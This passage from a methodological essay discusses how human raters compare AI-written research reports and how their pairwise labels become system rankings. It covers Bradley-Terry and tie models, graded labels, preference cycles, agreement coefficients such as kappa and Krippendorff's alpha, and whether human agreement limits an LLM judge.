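Another weakness of a weighted sum is that it lets one quality make up for the absence of another. If an office asked about buses and received a beautifully written report on trams, the report would still earn full marks for readability, although a person judging it as a whole would see that its readability did not matter. Priority orders and minimum requirements can deal with this case, but each has odd results of its own, as the bus reports show.

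Wu and colleagues tested how well several automated methods predicted a reviewer's overall preference on 80 pairs of reports. Their own system, which combines the separate criteria, matched the reviewer on 69 pairs. The same language model matched the reviewer on 67 pairs when it read both reports and judged them directly. A method that wrote new criteria for each pair matched on 63, and the scoring rules of the benchmarks that the queries came from matched on 51.

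A difference of two pairs in 80 could easily be chance, so the separate criteria brought no clear gain in predicting the reviewer's choice. The test also somewhat favours direct judgement, because the choice being predicted was a holistic preference. Separate criteria are therefore useful mainly for explaining a preference, and a project that has the resources should collect both separate ratings and an overall verdict. Wu and colleagues' reviewer gave one verdict overall and one on each of five qualities. Hwang and colleagues had their experts rate the separate qualities before awarding the medals, which may make the final verdict more considered but may also push it towards the qualities the researchers chose to ask about.

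### Whether raters check the facts

The instructions also determine which faults a rater can find. Someone who only reads Report B can find just one of its six faults, the sentence that is hard to follow. Under the Google rule, a rater who notices that sentence rates A Slightly Better, while one who overlooks it rates B Better. Under the priority order of Lv and colleagues, B wins either way. Han and colleagues allow raters to search the web to understand the query, which isn't the same as asking them to check the reports.

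Lv and colleagues ask raters to check whether citations are relevant and support the claims around them. They don't say how many to check, and the time they allow is enough for very few. Elicit, by contrast, asked its researchers to identify the five most important claims in each report and grade each for accuracy and for support from its citation. Hwang and colleagues asked for five to eight central claims per report in the longer version of their task. Identifying these claims and answering questions about relevance and coverage nearly doubled the time for three reports, to 90 minutes.

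Checking the central claims is a good use of limited time, because an error there does the most damage. But raters then choose what to check, and they may choose differently. When Hwang and colleagues compared their experts with an LLM judge, they found that the two had often assessed different claims. They had to run a second study in which 15 researchers checked claims fixed in advance. Anyone comparing two raters' fact checks will face the same problem.

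The instructions also need to define "supported". Elicit's reports cite specific passages, while most of its competitors cite whole papers, so the company expected a clear lead on citation support but didn't get one. Elicit suggests that the researchers may have accepted a link to a whole paper because that is normal in academic writing. In their second study, Hwang and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a claim as fully supported only if the cited sources backed every part of it.

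It is unclear how often such checks would change a verdict. Wu and colleagues' system looks up important claims and passes the findings to the LLM judge. When they withheld the findings, the system still matched the reviewer on exactly 69 of 80 pairs. The checks may seldom have revealed anything decisive. Or the reviewer, who received the query, some definitions and the two reports, may not have looked up the facts either. In that case, a judge that changed its verdict after finding a hidden error would not have matched the reviewer more often, and might have matched less often. Consistent with this, the system and the reviewer agreed less often on evidence than on any other quality, at 59%. To test whether fact-checking improves a judge, researchers need labels from people who have checked the facts.

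### Whose judgement a trained rater gives

Before starting work, raters in the study by Lv and colleagues had to judge 20 practice pairs and agree with the "gold" labels on at least 80% of them. The researchers had agreed on these labels after extensive discussion. Raters also had to pass a follow-up conversation with the lead annotator. The stated purpose was to align raters' understanding of the four qualities, not to impose a single correct taste.

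The test doesn't separate those two things, because it scores only the final choice. A rater who understands all four qualities perfectly but cares more about completeness than the researchers do will get pairs "wrong". The pass mark of 16 out of 20 is also demanding. Someone guessing would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it, so the test reliably excludes people who don't try. But a careful rater who shares the researchers' view on 70% of such pairs would have only about a 24% chance of passing, while one who shares it on 90% would have a 96% chance. Those who pass are therefore likely to have already agreed with the researchers, or to have learned to. This conflicts with the decision to leave the weights open to see how people trade the qualities off.

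Lv and colleagues kept checking raters during the work. One pair in 20 was a gold pair, and they paused and retrained any rater whose accuracy on these pairs fell below 80% "across a sliding window of 50 items". If this means 50 items of any kind, the window contains two or three gold pairs, and a single mistake is enough for a pause. If it means 50 gold pairs, the check would hardly ever have run, because 5,000 pairs with three labels each come to about 940 judgements per rater, fewer than 50 of them on gold pairs. The gold pairs also came from the calibration set, so raters may have remembered some of them from training.

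Other measures concern how carefully raters worked. No rater could judge more than 30 pairs a day or work for more than four hours without a break. At the suggested pace, 30 pairs take five to seven and a half hours, so the limit still allows a full day of dense reading. Raters earned a fixed amount per pair, which gave them a reason to hurry, and the flag on judgements under three minutes catches only extreme haste. Raters could hand back a pair outside their expertise. The lead annotator audited a random 2% of finished pairs and reviewed any batch with low agreement between raters.

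Training raters to match a gold standard makes sense when researchers want many people to apply one standard consistently, for example to train a model on it. The results then show how reports fare by the researchers' standard, and a paper should describe them that way, not as human preference in general. The same caution applies when researchers do the rating themselves. One member of the project team labelled the 80 pairs for Wu and colleagues, and although the reports were anonymous, one insider's labels can't show what other readers would prefer.

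A project that aims to learn what readers think can test whether raters pay attention without testing whether they agree. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) studied how different groups of people judge AI-generated images, so it had good reason not to filter out unusual opinions. It included five items with an expected answer of "Not at all harmful", and flagged raters who finished the whole task in under 20 minutes. A flag led to a manual review of how long the rater had spent on each item, not to automatic exclusion. For research reports, a comparable test would be a pair in which one report answers an unrelated query. A rater who prefers that report almost certainly hasn't read it, however they weigh errors against gaps.

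## Turning preference labels into a ranking of systems

Once raters have labelled the pairs, researchers can compare two systems by counting wins. With nine systems, there are 36 pairwise win rates, and most readers want one score per system. To get those scores, researchers need a theory of how a system's quality affects raters' labels.

### Thurstone's noisy comparisons

Most theories of how to turn preferences into a ranking go back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. One of its examples is judging which of two handwriting samples is better. A person who compares the same two samples more than once doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the perceived quality of each sample varies around a typical value, and that the person prefers whichever seems better at that moment. The better sample will nearly always win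 if the gap in quality is large, but will often lose if the gap is small, so the share of wins shows how far apart the two samples are.

In the simplest version, each sample's perceived quality follows a bell curve of the same width, and a rater's impression of one sample doesn't affect their impression of the other. If one sample wins 69% of the time, its typical quality is then about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the other's, and if it wins 84% of the time, about 1.4 standard deviations higher.

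These assumptions can fail for research reports. A system that writes some excellent reports and some useless ones has a wider curve than a consistent system. Thurstone began with one person judging many times, and extended the method to groups only if they weren't "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Hwang and colleagues' experts differed widely in how much weight they gave citations, which comes close to such a split. With raters this divided, a single score for each system may not match any rater's view.

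### The Bradley-Terry formula

The formula that researchers now use most often dates from 1952 and carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Each system has a strength, which is a positive number, and

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

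Suppose three systems answer the same 30 queries. A beats B on 20 of them, B beats C on 20, and A beats C on 24. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 4/6 and 2/3 are both 67% and 4/5 is 80%. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well, since only the ratios matter.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of systems that nobody has compared. If raters had never seen A next to C, the other two results would still imply that A beats C 80% of the time. Thurstone's simplest version gives 80.6% from the same data. The two methods usually give very similar results in practice, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) notes, so the choice between them makes little difference.

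Indirect evidence of this kind can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Wu and colleagues treated each of seven research systems as a newcomer and compared its reports with those of two opponents per query instead of all six. The newcomer's total score changed by 0.3 points out of 100 on average. It kept its exact rank in 93% of trials, but in only 74% when the newcomer was Claude and 78% when it was LongCat. Those two systems' scores from the full set of comparisons were half a point apart.

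Real results rarely fit exactly. If A had beaten C on only 18 of the 30 queries, the best-fitting strengths would be about 2.1, 1.4 and 1. They imply that A beats B 59% of the time and C 68% of the time, whereas the actual figures were 67% and 60%. The fitted strengths reproduce each system's total number of wins but not its record against each opponent.

The strengths are also purely relative. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) points out that two people can state identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Researchers can put the results of two studies on one scale only if the studies share at least one item.

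### Three ways to count ties

Suppose raters compare systems A and B on 100 queries. A wins 40, B wins 35, and 25 are ties. A's win rate is 40% if ties count as losses for A, 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 53.3% if the researchers drop the ties. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "40%" may assume B won the other 60%.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so many projects count them as half a win for each side. Two extensions of the formula give ties a probability. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of systems A and B, A wins with probability *a* / (*a* + κ*b*), where a larger κ means more ties. In the Davidson model of 1970, the probabilities of a win for A, a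 win for B and a tie are in the proportions *a* : *b* : ν√(*ab*), where a larger ν means more ties.

The models can be compared on a system that is four times as strong as its opponent, with κ and ν set so that equally strong systems would tie 25% of the time:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Davidson | 63% | 21% | 16% |

Under Davidson's model, wins for A and B stay in the ratio of their strengths, 4 to 1. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't have this property, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) identifies as the main theoretical difference between the two. The difference also affects whether it is safer to drop ties or count them as half-wins. If Davidson's model is right, dropping the ties gives A 80% of the remaining comparisons, matching the Bradley-Terry formula, while counting half-wins gives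 only 74%. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, dropping the ties gives 84%, which exaggerates A's lead, and counting half-wins gives 79%.

The order of the systems is often the same whichever method researchers use. In an example that Cattelan analyses, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities for a term abroad and were allowed to answer "no preference". Counting those answers as half-wins gave London a score of 0.98 and Paris 0.56. A model with a tie threshold gave 1.00 and 0.57, and ranked all six universities in the same order.

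Both tie models assume that ties are most common between systems of similar quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 160,000 votes from a public website for comparing chatbots. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes, and systems with similar ratings tied about as often as systems with very different ratings. The query mattered more: ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Leaving ties out of the rating updates made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, by 0.5–3% in relative terms depending on the rating method. Research queries are rarely easy and seldom have one exact answer, so ties between long reports may have other causes. But the result is still a good reason not to assume that two systems are equally good because they often tie.

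A ranking also needs a rule for counting labels that mark both outputs as bad. *CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that operate computers, lets raters mark both results as unacceptable. It counts this label as a tie in the ratings, because the rater preferred neither result, but keeps it separate in the data. The safest course is to publish the number of wins, losses and each kind of tie, so that readers can apply their own rule.

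### Putting numbers on graded labels

With graded labels, the ranking can also depend on how many points each grade is worth. Suppose raters find A slightly better on six queries and B much better on four. A wins 60% of the comparisons. But if "slightly better" counts as 1 point and "much better" as 3, with B's wins counted as negative, A's average is (6 − 12)/10 = −0.6, and B is ahead. B leads whenever "much better" is worth more than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better".

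Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, offers a way to use graded labels without first deciding what each is worth. In the cumulative-logit model, the rater perceives a difference between two items, made up of the true difference in merit plus noise. Cutpoints divide the possible differences into bands, and each band has a label. With *J* labels, numbered from the worst result for A to the best,

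P(label *j* or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cutpoint *j* − (merit of A − merit of B))))

A computer estimates the merits and cutpoints together from the labels. With two labels the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, and with three to Rao-Kupper.

Agresti fitted the model to a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-label scale. A perceived difference of up to 0.37 counted as no preference, up to 0.83 as mild, up to 2.40 as moderate, and anything larger as strong. The best and worst ribbons were 1.94 apart. For that pair, the model predicts about 12 strong, 11 moderate and 2 mild preferences for the better ribbon; the secretaries gave 12, 13 and 1.

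The moderate band is more than three times as wide as the mild one, so the labels don't mark equal steps in perceived difference. An average grade can still be reasonable. Agresti fitted a second model, which does assign a number to each label, and tested equally spaced scores of 1, 2 and 3 against scores estimated from the data. The estimated scores of 1.9, 2.3 and 3 didn't fit significantly better. Equal spacing was therefore defensible for the ribbons, although 300 judgements are too few to rule out quite uneven spacing.

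Wu and colleagues use the cumulative-logit model for their five-level comparisons of research reports, so ties and strength of preference count. They then assign the levels values of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and calculate each report's expected score against its rivals. This scoring reintroduces the assumption that the levels are equally spaced, which affects the size of the gaps between reports and therefore the weighted totals.

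Training a reward model raises the same problem. For *Llama 2*, for example, Meta tried values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four degrees of preference. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that such values are chosen by intuition and need retuning whenever the labels change. Their reward models instead learn the cutpoints between labels from the data, and predict the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

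Treating the steps between labels as equal is easiest to defend when the instructions define them that way. Wang and colleagues come fairly close by tying their labels to gaps on a five-point helpfulness scale, although their top label covers every gap of two points or more. Han and colleagues' scale is poorly suited to equal steps because its Better label covers both a lead in helpfulness alone and a lead in comprehensiveness alone, which are not equally valuable.

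To check whether the spacing of the values affects the ranking, researchers can count how often each system is at least slightly better, at least better, and much better. If one system leads on at least one count and trails on none, it has the higher average under any increasing set of values. In the example of ten queries, A leads 6 to 4 on the first count but trails 0 to 4 on the other two, so which system has the higher average depends on the values chosen.

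Agresti's model doesn't settle it either, because it assumes that the system with more merit leads on every measure. It can't represent a system that is usually a little better and sometimes much worse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) warn in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that people may prefer the system that loses most comparisons if the other one sometimes fails catastrophically. For the transport office buying buses, one disastrous report could cost more than many slightly better ones would save. A developer who suspects such failures should examine the worst losses, since neither the 60% nor the −0.6 reveals them.

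Scoring each report separately doesn't avoid the problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging ratings on a 1-to-5 scale can reverse a true preference. Suppose a rater always rounds up to the next whole number. The rater's exact opinion of every report from system X is 2.9, so each one gets a 3. System Y's reports alternate between 2.1 and 3.1, so they get 3 and 4. X is better on average, 2.9 to 2.6, but Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.

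### What rater errors do to a win rate

Raters can make mistakes, which this section has ignored so far. If one report in each pair really is better and raters pick it 81% of the time, two raters making independent errors would agree on 69% of pairs (0.81² + 0.19²). Han and colleagues reported the same level of agreement, but their scale had seven labels, so the match is only a rough guide.

At this error rate, a true win rate of 70% for system A appears as about 62% (0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19), so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to about 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting this smaller lead at the usual 95% confidence level, a study needs roughly 125 pairs, compared with 47 if raters made no errors. For a true win rate of 55%, rater errors raise the number of pairs needed from about 780 to about 2,040.

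Having three raters judge every pair and taking the majority raises accuracy from 81% to about 91%, if their errors are independent. The study then needs only 73 pairs, but 219 judgements. If the only aim is to find out which system is better, and new reports are easy to produce, collecting one label each on more pairs is more efficient. Double scoring is still worthwhile because one label per pair isn't enough to measure how reliable the raters are.

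Extra labels on the same pair also don't count as new queries. When several people judge one pair, *CoArena* enters only their consensus, since entering three labels separately would triple the pair's weight. Labels from the same rater can also be correlated. Agresti had 53 students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in all three pairings. An overall test for differences between the drinks was significant when the analysis treated each student's three answers as independent (*p* = 0.02), but not when it allowed for correlation between them (*p* = 0.18).

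Random rater errors shrink the better system's lead, but it will still come out ahead given enough queries, as long as raters are right more than half the time and equally often whichever system wrote the better report. In the example with a true win rate of 70%, a developer could safely choose A from several hundred labels. Individual labels are much less trustworthy. A label that favours A is right 91% of the time, but one that favours B is right only 65% of the time.

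The result changes if the errors favour one system. Suppose A has the better report on 60% of queries and raters are again right 81% of the time. If the errors are random, A's measured win rate is 56%. If every error goes against A, perhaps because its reports are shorter, the measured rate is 41% and the worse system ranks first. Adding more queries would narrow the confidence interval around 41% without correcting the bias.

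### When preferences go in circles

All the models above place systems on a single line, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Fang and colleagues call this condition strong stochastic transitivity. The earlier results in which A beat C on only 18 of 30 queries don't meet it, though with so few queries that could be chance. The condition fails completely in a preference cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

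Some cycles are only noise. If three systems are equally good and raters choose at random, one query in four will produce a cycle. Even with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula implies cycles on about 18% of queries if the three labels are independent. The Bradley-Terry model therefore allows for cycles on single queries, but a cycle in win rates over many queries is evidence against it.

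A careful rater can also produce cycles when there are several criteria. Suppose three reports rank as follows:

| Place | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A rater can prefer report A to B, B to C, and C to A while consistently following a sensible rule, such as choosing the report that wins on more criteria.

Priority orders can also produce a cycle. Suppose a rater puts accuracy first but ignores a difference of one or two faults and then chooses the more complete report. Report A has no faults and four gaps, B has two of each, and C has four faults and no gaps. The rater prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair differs by only two faults and the preferred report has fewer gaps. But the rater prefers A to C, because a difference of four faults is too large to ignore. A weighted sum of fixed scores can't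 produce a cycle. The Google rule can't either, provided that raters give each report the same two levels in every comparison.

When cycles persist, a single score per system hides them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting such a model to data with many short cycles can make rankings unstable or distorted. It isn't clear how common cycles are in comparisons of research reports. Wu and colleagues found them in only 0.3% of the triples they checked, but they checked one criterion at a time, which excludes cycles that arise from combining criteria.

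Researchers can instead rank systems by their average win rate against all the others, which they can calculate even when there are cycles. But the ranking depends on which systems are included. In the cycle above, all three systems average 50%. Adding a fourth that performs exactly like B raises A's average to 56% and lowers C's to 44%, although no report by A or C has changed. A table of win rates for every pair would show why.

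## Measuring agreement when each pair is scored twice

Scoring each pair twice gives it two labels. Several coefficients summarise how well these labels match, and the same labels can show mediocre agreement on one and excellent agreement on another.

### One table of labels, several coefficients

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs on a seven-label scale. In this invented table, each row is a label from rater 1 and each column a label from rater 2. The 3 in the top row means that on three pairs rater 1 chose "A much better" and rater 2 chose "A better".

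| | A much better | A better | A slightly better | Same | B slightly better | B better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A much better** | 6 | 3 | | | | | |
| **A better** | 3 | 10 | 4 | | 1 | 1 | |
| **A slightly better** | | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| **Same** | | | 2 | 4 | 2 | | |
| **B slightly better** | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | |
| **B better** | | 1 | 1 | | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| **B much better** | | | | | | 3 | 6 |

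Raw agreement is 52%, the total of the diagonal, where the labels match.

Some of those matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept the same label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Each rater used "A much better" on 9% of pairs, so both would use it on 0.8% of pairs by chance (0.09 × 0.09). These chance matches total 16% across all seven labels, so kappa is (0.52 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

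Plain kappa treats "A better" against "A much better" as no less serious than "A better" against "B better". Weighted kappa takes account of the distance between labels:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed average distance / average distance expected by luck)

The raters' labels are 0.68 steps apart on average, compared with 2.13 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.68. Many researchers square the distances, which makes a four-step disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement and raises kappa here to 0.82. Both versions assume that the steps are equal, which is doubtful for a scale like that of Han and colleagues.

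Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, so a 3–0 vote scores 1 and a 2–1 vote scores one third. It pools all the raters' label frequencies to estimate how often they would agree by chance, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's frequencies separate. Pooling can make little difference. In an example from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), two people agree on 70 of 100 items, and the result is 0.348 with separate frequencies and 0.341 with pooled ones.

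Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, any suitable distance measure, and missing labels, so it is convenient when raters take turns. For the table above, alpha is 0.43 if all disagreements count equally and 0.82 with squared distances, the same as the matching kappas.

Rules of thumb for these coefficients are therefore hard to apply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. By that rule, agreement on the same 100 pairs of labels is unacceptable, acceptable or strong, depending on the weights.

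### What happens when labels are merged

Researchers often collect detailed labels and then report agreement on fewer:

| Labels | Pairs | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 100 | 52% | 0.43 |
| A better, same, B better | 100 | 80% | 0.65 |
| A better, not better | 100 | 84% | 0.68 |
| A better, B better (no ties) | 88 | 86% | 0.73 |

Merging labels can't lower raw agreement, because labels that matched before still match. It also makes matches by luck more common. Raters who choose at random match a third of the time with three equally common labels and half the time with two. Kappa corrects for luck, and it rises here only because most of the disagreements are about strength. Two raters who always agreed on strength but guessed the winner would have a kappa of 0.33 with four equally common labels, and 0 once the strengths were merged.

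The last row leaves out the 12 pairs that at least one rater called a tie. Those are probably the hardest pairs, so the 86% applies to an easier set.

A raw agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how many labels the raters could choose from. Lv and colleagues report 71.4% agreement, but their raters had only two labels and would have matched half the time by guessing. Han and colleagues' 69% is slightly lower, but it is a much better result if they counted exact matches on seven labels.

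### When a coefficient misleads

Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether they are the same. Suppose the scale is −2 for "A better", −1 for "A slightly better", 0 for "same", 1 for "B slightly better" and 2 for "B better". If one rater gives three pairs −2, −1 and 0 and the other gives them 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the raters disagree about the result of every pair.

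Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this problem in their own data in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Three Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The correlations between raters were 0.17 to 0.18, which the researchers first described as "low but positive agreement". But the raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such gaps as disagreement, was 0.014, close to the 0 expected by chance.

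Every rater scored every system, so a generous rater would raise all the scores without necessarily changing the ranking. A low alpha can therefore overstate how much raters disagree about the ranking. It didn't in this study, where the raters' average scores for the eight systems were also nearly unrelated, with rank correlations of −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07. In a side-by-side comparison, the equivalent of generosity is a lean towards one report, which can change the winner.

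Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being low when raters agree on most items. For *PairPref*, a benchmark of when AI assistants should apply a user's preferences, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two people check whether the requests in 400 situations were natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they rejected none of the same ones. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations, but two people with those acceptance rates would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.010. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a milder case, in which three annotators were unanimous on 84% of items but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less affected when most items get the same label, was 0.88.

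Both figures are correct. The annotators in *PairPref* agreed that nearly all the requests were fine, but they showed no ability to agree on which ones weren't. There were too few exceptions to measure that ability well.

The same thing can happen when one system wins nearly every comparison. Suppose two raters each prefer system A on 95 of 100 pairs. They both choose A on 91 pairs and both choose B on one. If their choices are recorded as "system A" or "system B", agreement is 92% and kappa is 0.16. If their choices are recorded as "left report" or "right report", with the order shuffled across pairs but the same for both raters, agreement is still 92% but kappa is about 0.84. The lower kappa measures whether the raters agree on which queries B won, and the higher one measures whether they choose the same report. Papers should state which labels they used.

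### From agreement to accuracy

The calculation that links 81% accuracy to 69% agreement also works in reverse. It assumes that one report in every pair really is better, that raters must pick a winner, and that they err independently. If each rater is right with probability *q*, then

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Lv and colleagues' agreement rate of 71.4% gives a *q* of about 0.83. A majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which has probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or about 92%. The equation for *q* has a second solution, about 0.17, because raters who are wrong 83% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 83% of the time. The calculation therefore also has to assume that raters are right more often than not.

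The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may agree because they share a prejudice. Suppose that on one pair in five, the worse report is long and padded, and raters prefer it 83% of the time. Agreement is still 71.4%, but a single rater's accuracy falls to 70% and a three-rater majority's to 75%.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves an upper limit on rater accuracy that allows for some shared errors. It assumes only that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. If the raters are equally accurate, their accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement, so the limit here is about 84.5%. The theorem gives no minimum accuracy, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

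### Is human agreement a ceiling for an automated judge?

Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. Their model matches the majority label on 65.7% of test pairs, and they say this closes most of the gap.

The view that human agreement limits machine performance is common but has little support. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that take this view, but neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that establishes it. They did find 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above human agreement. Most of these comparisons are loose, because they compare a system's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, with a different kind of figure for the humans. In one of the papers reporting these systems, which is about detecting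 lies, people agreed little more than they would by chance and spotted lies only slightly better than chance, so a system with modest skill could beat them.

The formula for independent errors also contradicts the claim. A perfect judge matches a single rater whenever that rater is right, which is 83% of the time. Two raters match less often, 71.4% of the time, because a mistake by either one usually causes a disagreement. A perfect judge would match the majority of three raters 92% of the time. On these assumptions, Lv and colleagues' model could improve by 26 points, not 6. A better human benchmark would be the agreement between a new rater and the majority of three others, which would be 78%.

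Under different assumptions, however, the ceiling does exist. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, divide items into easy ones, on which all raters agree, and hard ones, on which each rater chooses a label at random. If the labels are equally common, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Lv and colleagues' kappa of 0.428 would then mean that 42.8% of their pairs were easy and 57.2% were hard. No judge can match a random label more than half the time, so the best possible score is 42.8% plus half of 57.2%, or 71.4%.

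| If raters agree on 71.4% of two-way choices | Same error rate on every pair | Easy pairs and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible match with one rater | 83% | 71% |
| Best possible match with a majority of three | 92% | 71% |
| Four raters split two against two | 12% | 21% |

Real pairs probably fall between these extremes, with some clear, some close and many in the middle. Let *m* be the share of all potential raters who would choose the more popular report in a pair. A judge that always picks the more popular report matches a random rater with probability *m*. Two random raters match with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)², which is never higher than *m* and equals it only if raters are unanimous or evenly split. The highest possible rate of agreement with a single rater is therefore between 71.4%, the rate at which human raters agree with each other, and 83%.

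The share of unanimous votes among three raters doesn't narrow this range, because with two labels it can be calculated from raw agreement. A fourth rater would help, since the expected number of 2–2 splits differs between the two extremes.

Many projects now check whether an LLM judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between humans was 0.801, and the judges that the paper classes as human-like had kappas with humans of 0.781 to 0.816.

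Comparing judge-human agreement with agreement between humans is fair only if both are measured against the same kind of label. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with labels pooled from five experts, but compares the experts with one another. This favours the judges, because pooling removes some of the individual experts' noise. The paper also reports the judge's kappa with each expert separately, a fairer measure, which ranges from 0.66 to 0.88.

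*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) instead estimates the ceiling from how often single raters match the pooled labels, and warns that models may exceed it. The pool apparently includes the rater's own label, which raises the estimate. At Lv and colleagues' level of agreement, a rater would match the majority 86% of the time if it included their own vote, and 78% of the time if it came from three other people. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the ceiling from half the raters and scoring models against the other half.

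That paper treats a model that clearly beats the ceiling as a warning of a problem such as leaked test labels. Xu and colleagues treat a similar result as evidence that the model is more accurate than the average person, and conclude that this is probably true of some sentiment classifiers. Which interpretation is right depends on whether there is a correct answer independent of people's judgments.

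### Errors or differences in taste

Raters may also disagree because they value different things. Suppose that 83% of raters care most about coverage and 17% care most about accuracy, and that in every pair one report has better coverage and the other is more accurate. Two random raters will agree 71.4% of the time, as they would if everyone valued the same things but made mistakes on 17% of pairs.

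A majority of three raters would choose the report with better coverage 92% of the time. That figure now measures how reliably the vote reflects the more common preference, rather than how often the vote is correct. A larger panel would reflect that preference more reliably, but it would still give the wrong recommendation to a reader who cares most about accuracy.

In the bus example, a rater who misses Report B's wrong year gives the same label as one who notices it but still thinks battery life matters more. The first rater has made an error, while the second has different priorities. Lv and colleagues attribute most of their model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs, but you can't tell from an agreement figure whether the pairs were ambiguous, the raters were careless or their priorities differed.

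To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which raters disagreed with each other. If raters make random errors at the same rate, any two of them will agree about equally often. In the two-tastes example, raters always agree if they share a priority and never agree otherwise. Random errors also average out over many queries, while differences in taste persist.

Sadab and Sakhawat could test how much their results depended on the choice of raters, because each of their three raters had scored every system on every sentence. The raters' disagreement about the systems was larger than the differences between the systems. An analysis that considered only these three raters found significant differences in 19 of 28 pairs of systems, but one that treated them as a sample of possible raters found none. When the raters were removed one at a time, the top system changed in two cases out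 of three.

They estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Three people are too few to estimate precisely how much tastes vary, and emojis differ greatly from research reports, so the figure of 27 isn't a guide for other projects. But the reasoning still applies to them. Collecting one label each on more pairs is efficient when errors are random, but it helps much less when tastes differ, unless the extra labels come from extra people.

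A rater's stable preference may still be a bias. One of the three raters strongly favoured answers with more emojis. The statistics can show that this preference was consistent, but not whether it was a reasonable view of quality.

### What a third rater, a repeat or an adjudicator adds

When two raters disagree, their labels don't show who is right. If a study has only two raters, their labels also can't show which of them is better overall. An agreement rate of 71.4% could come from two raters who are each right 83% of the time, or from one who is always right and another who is right 71% of the time.

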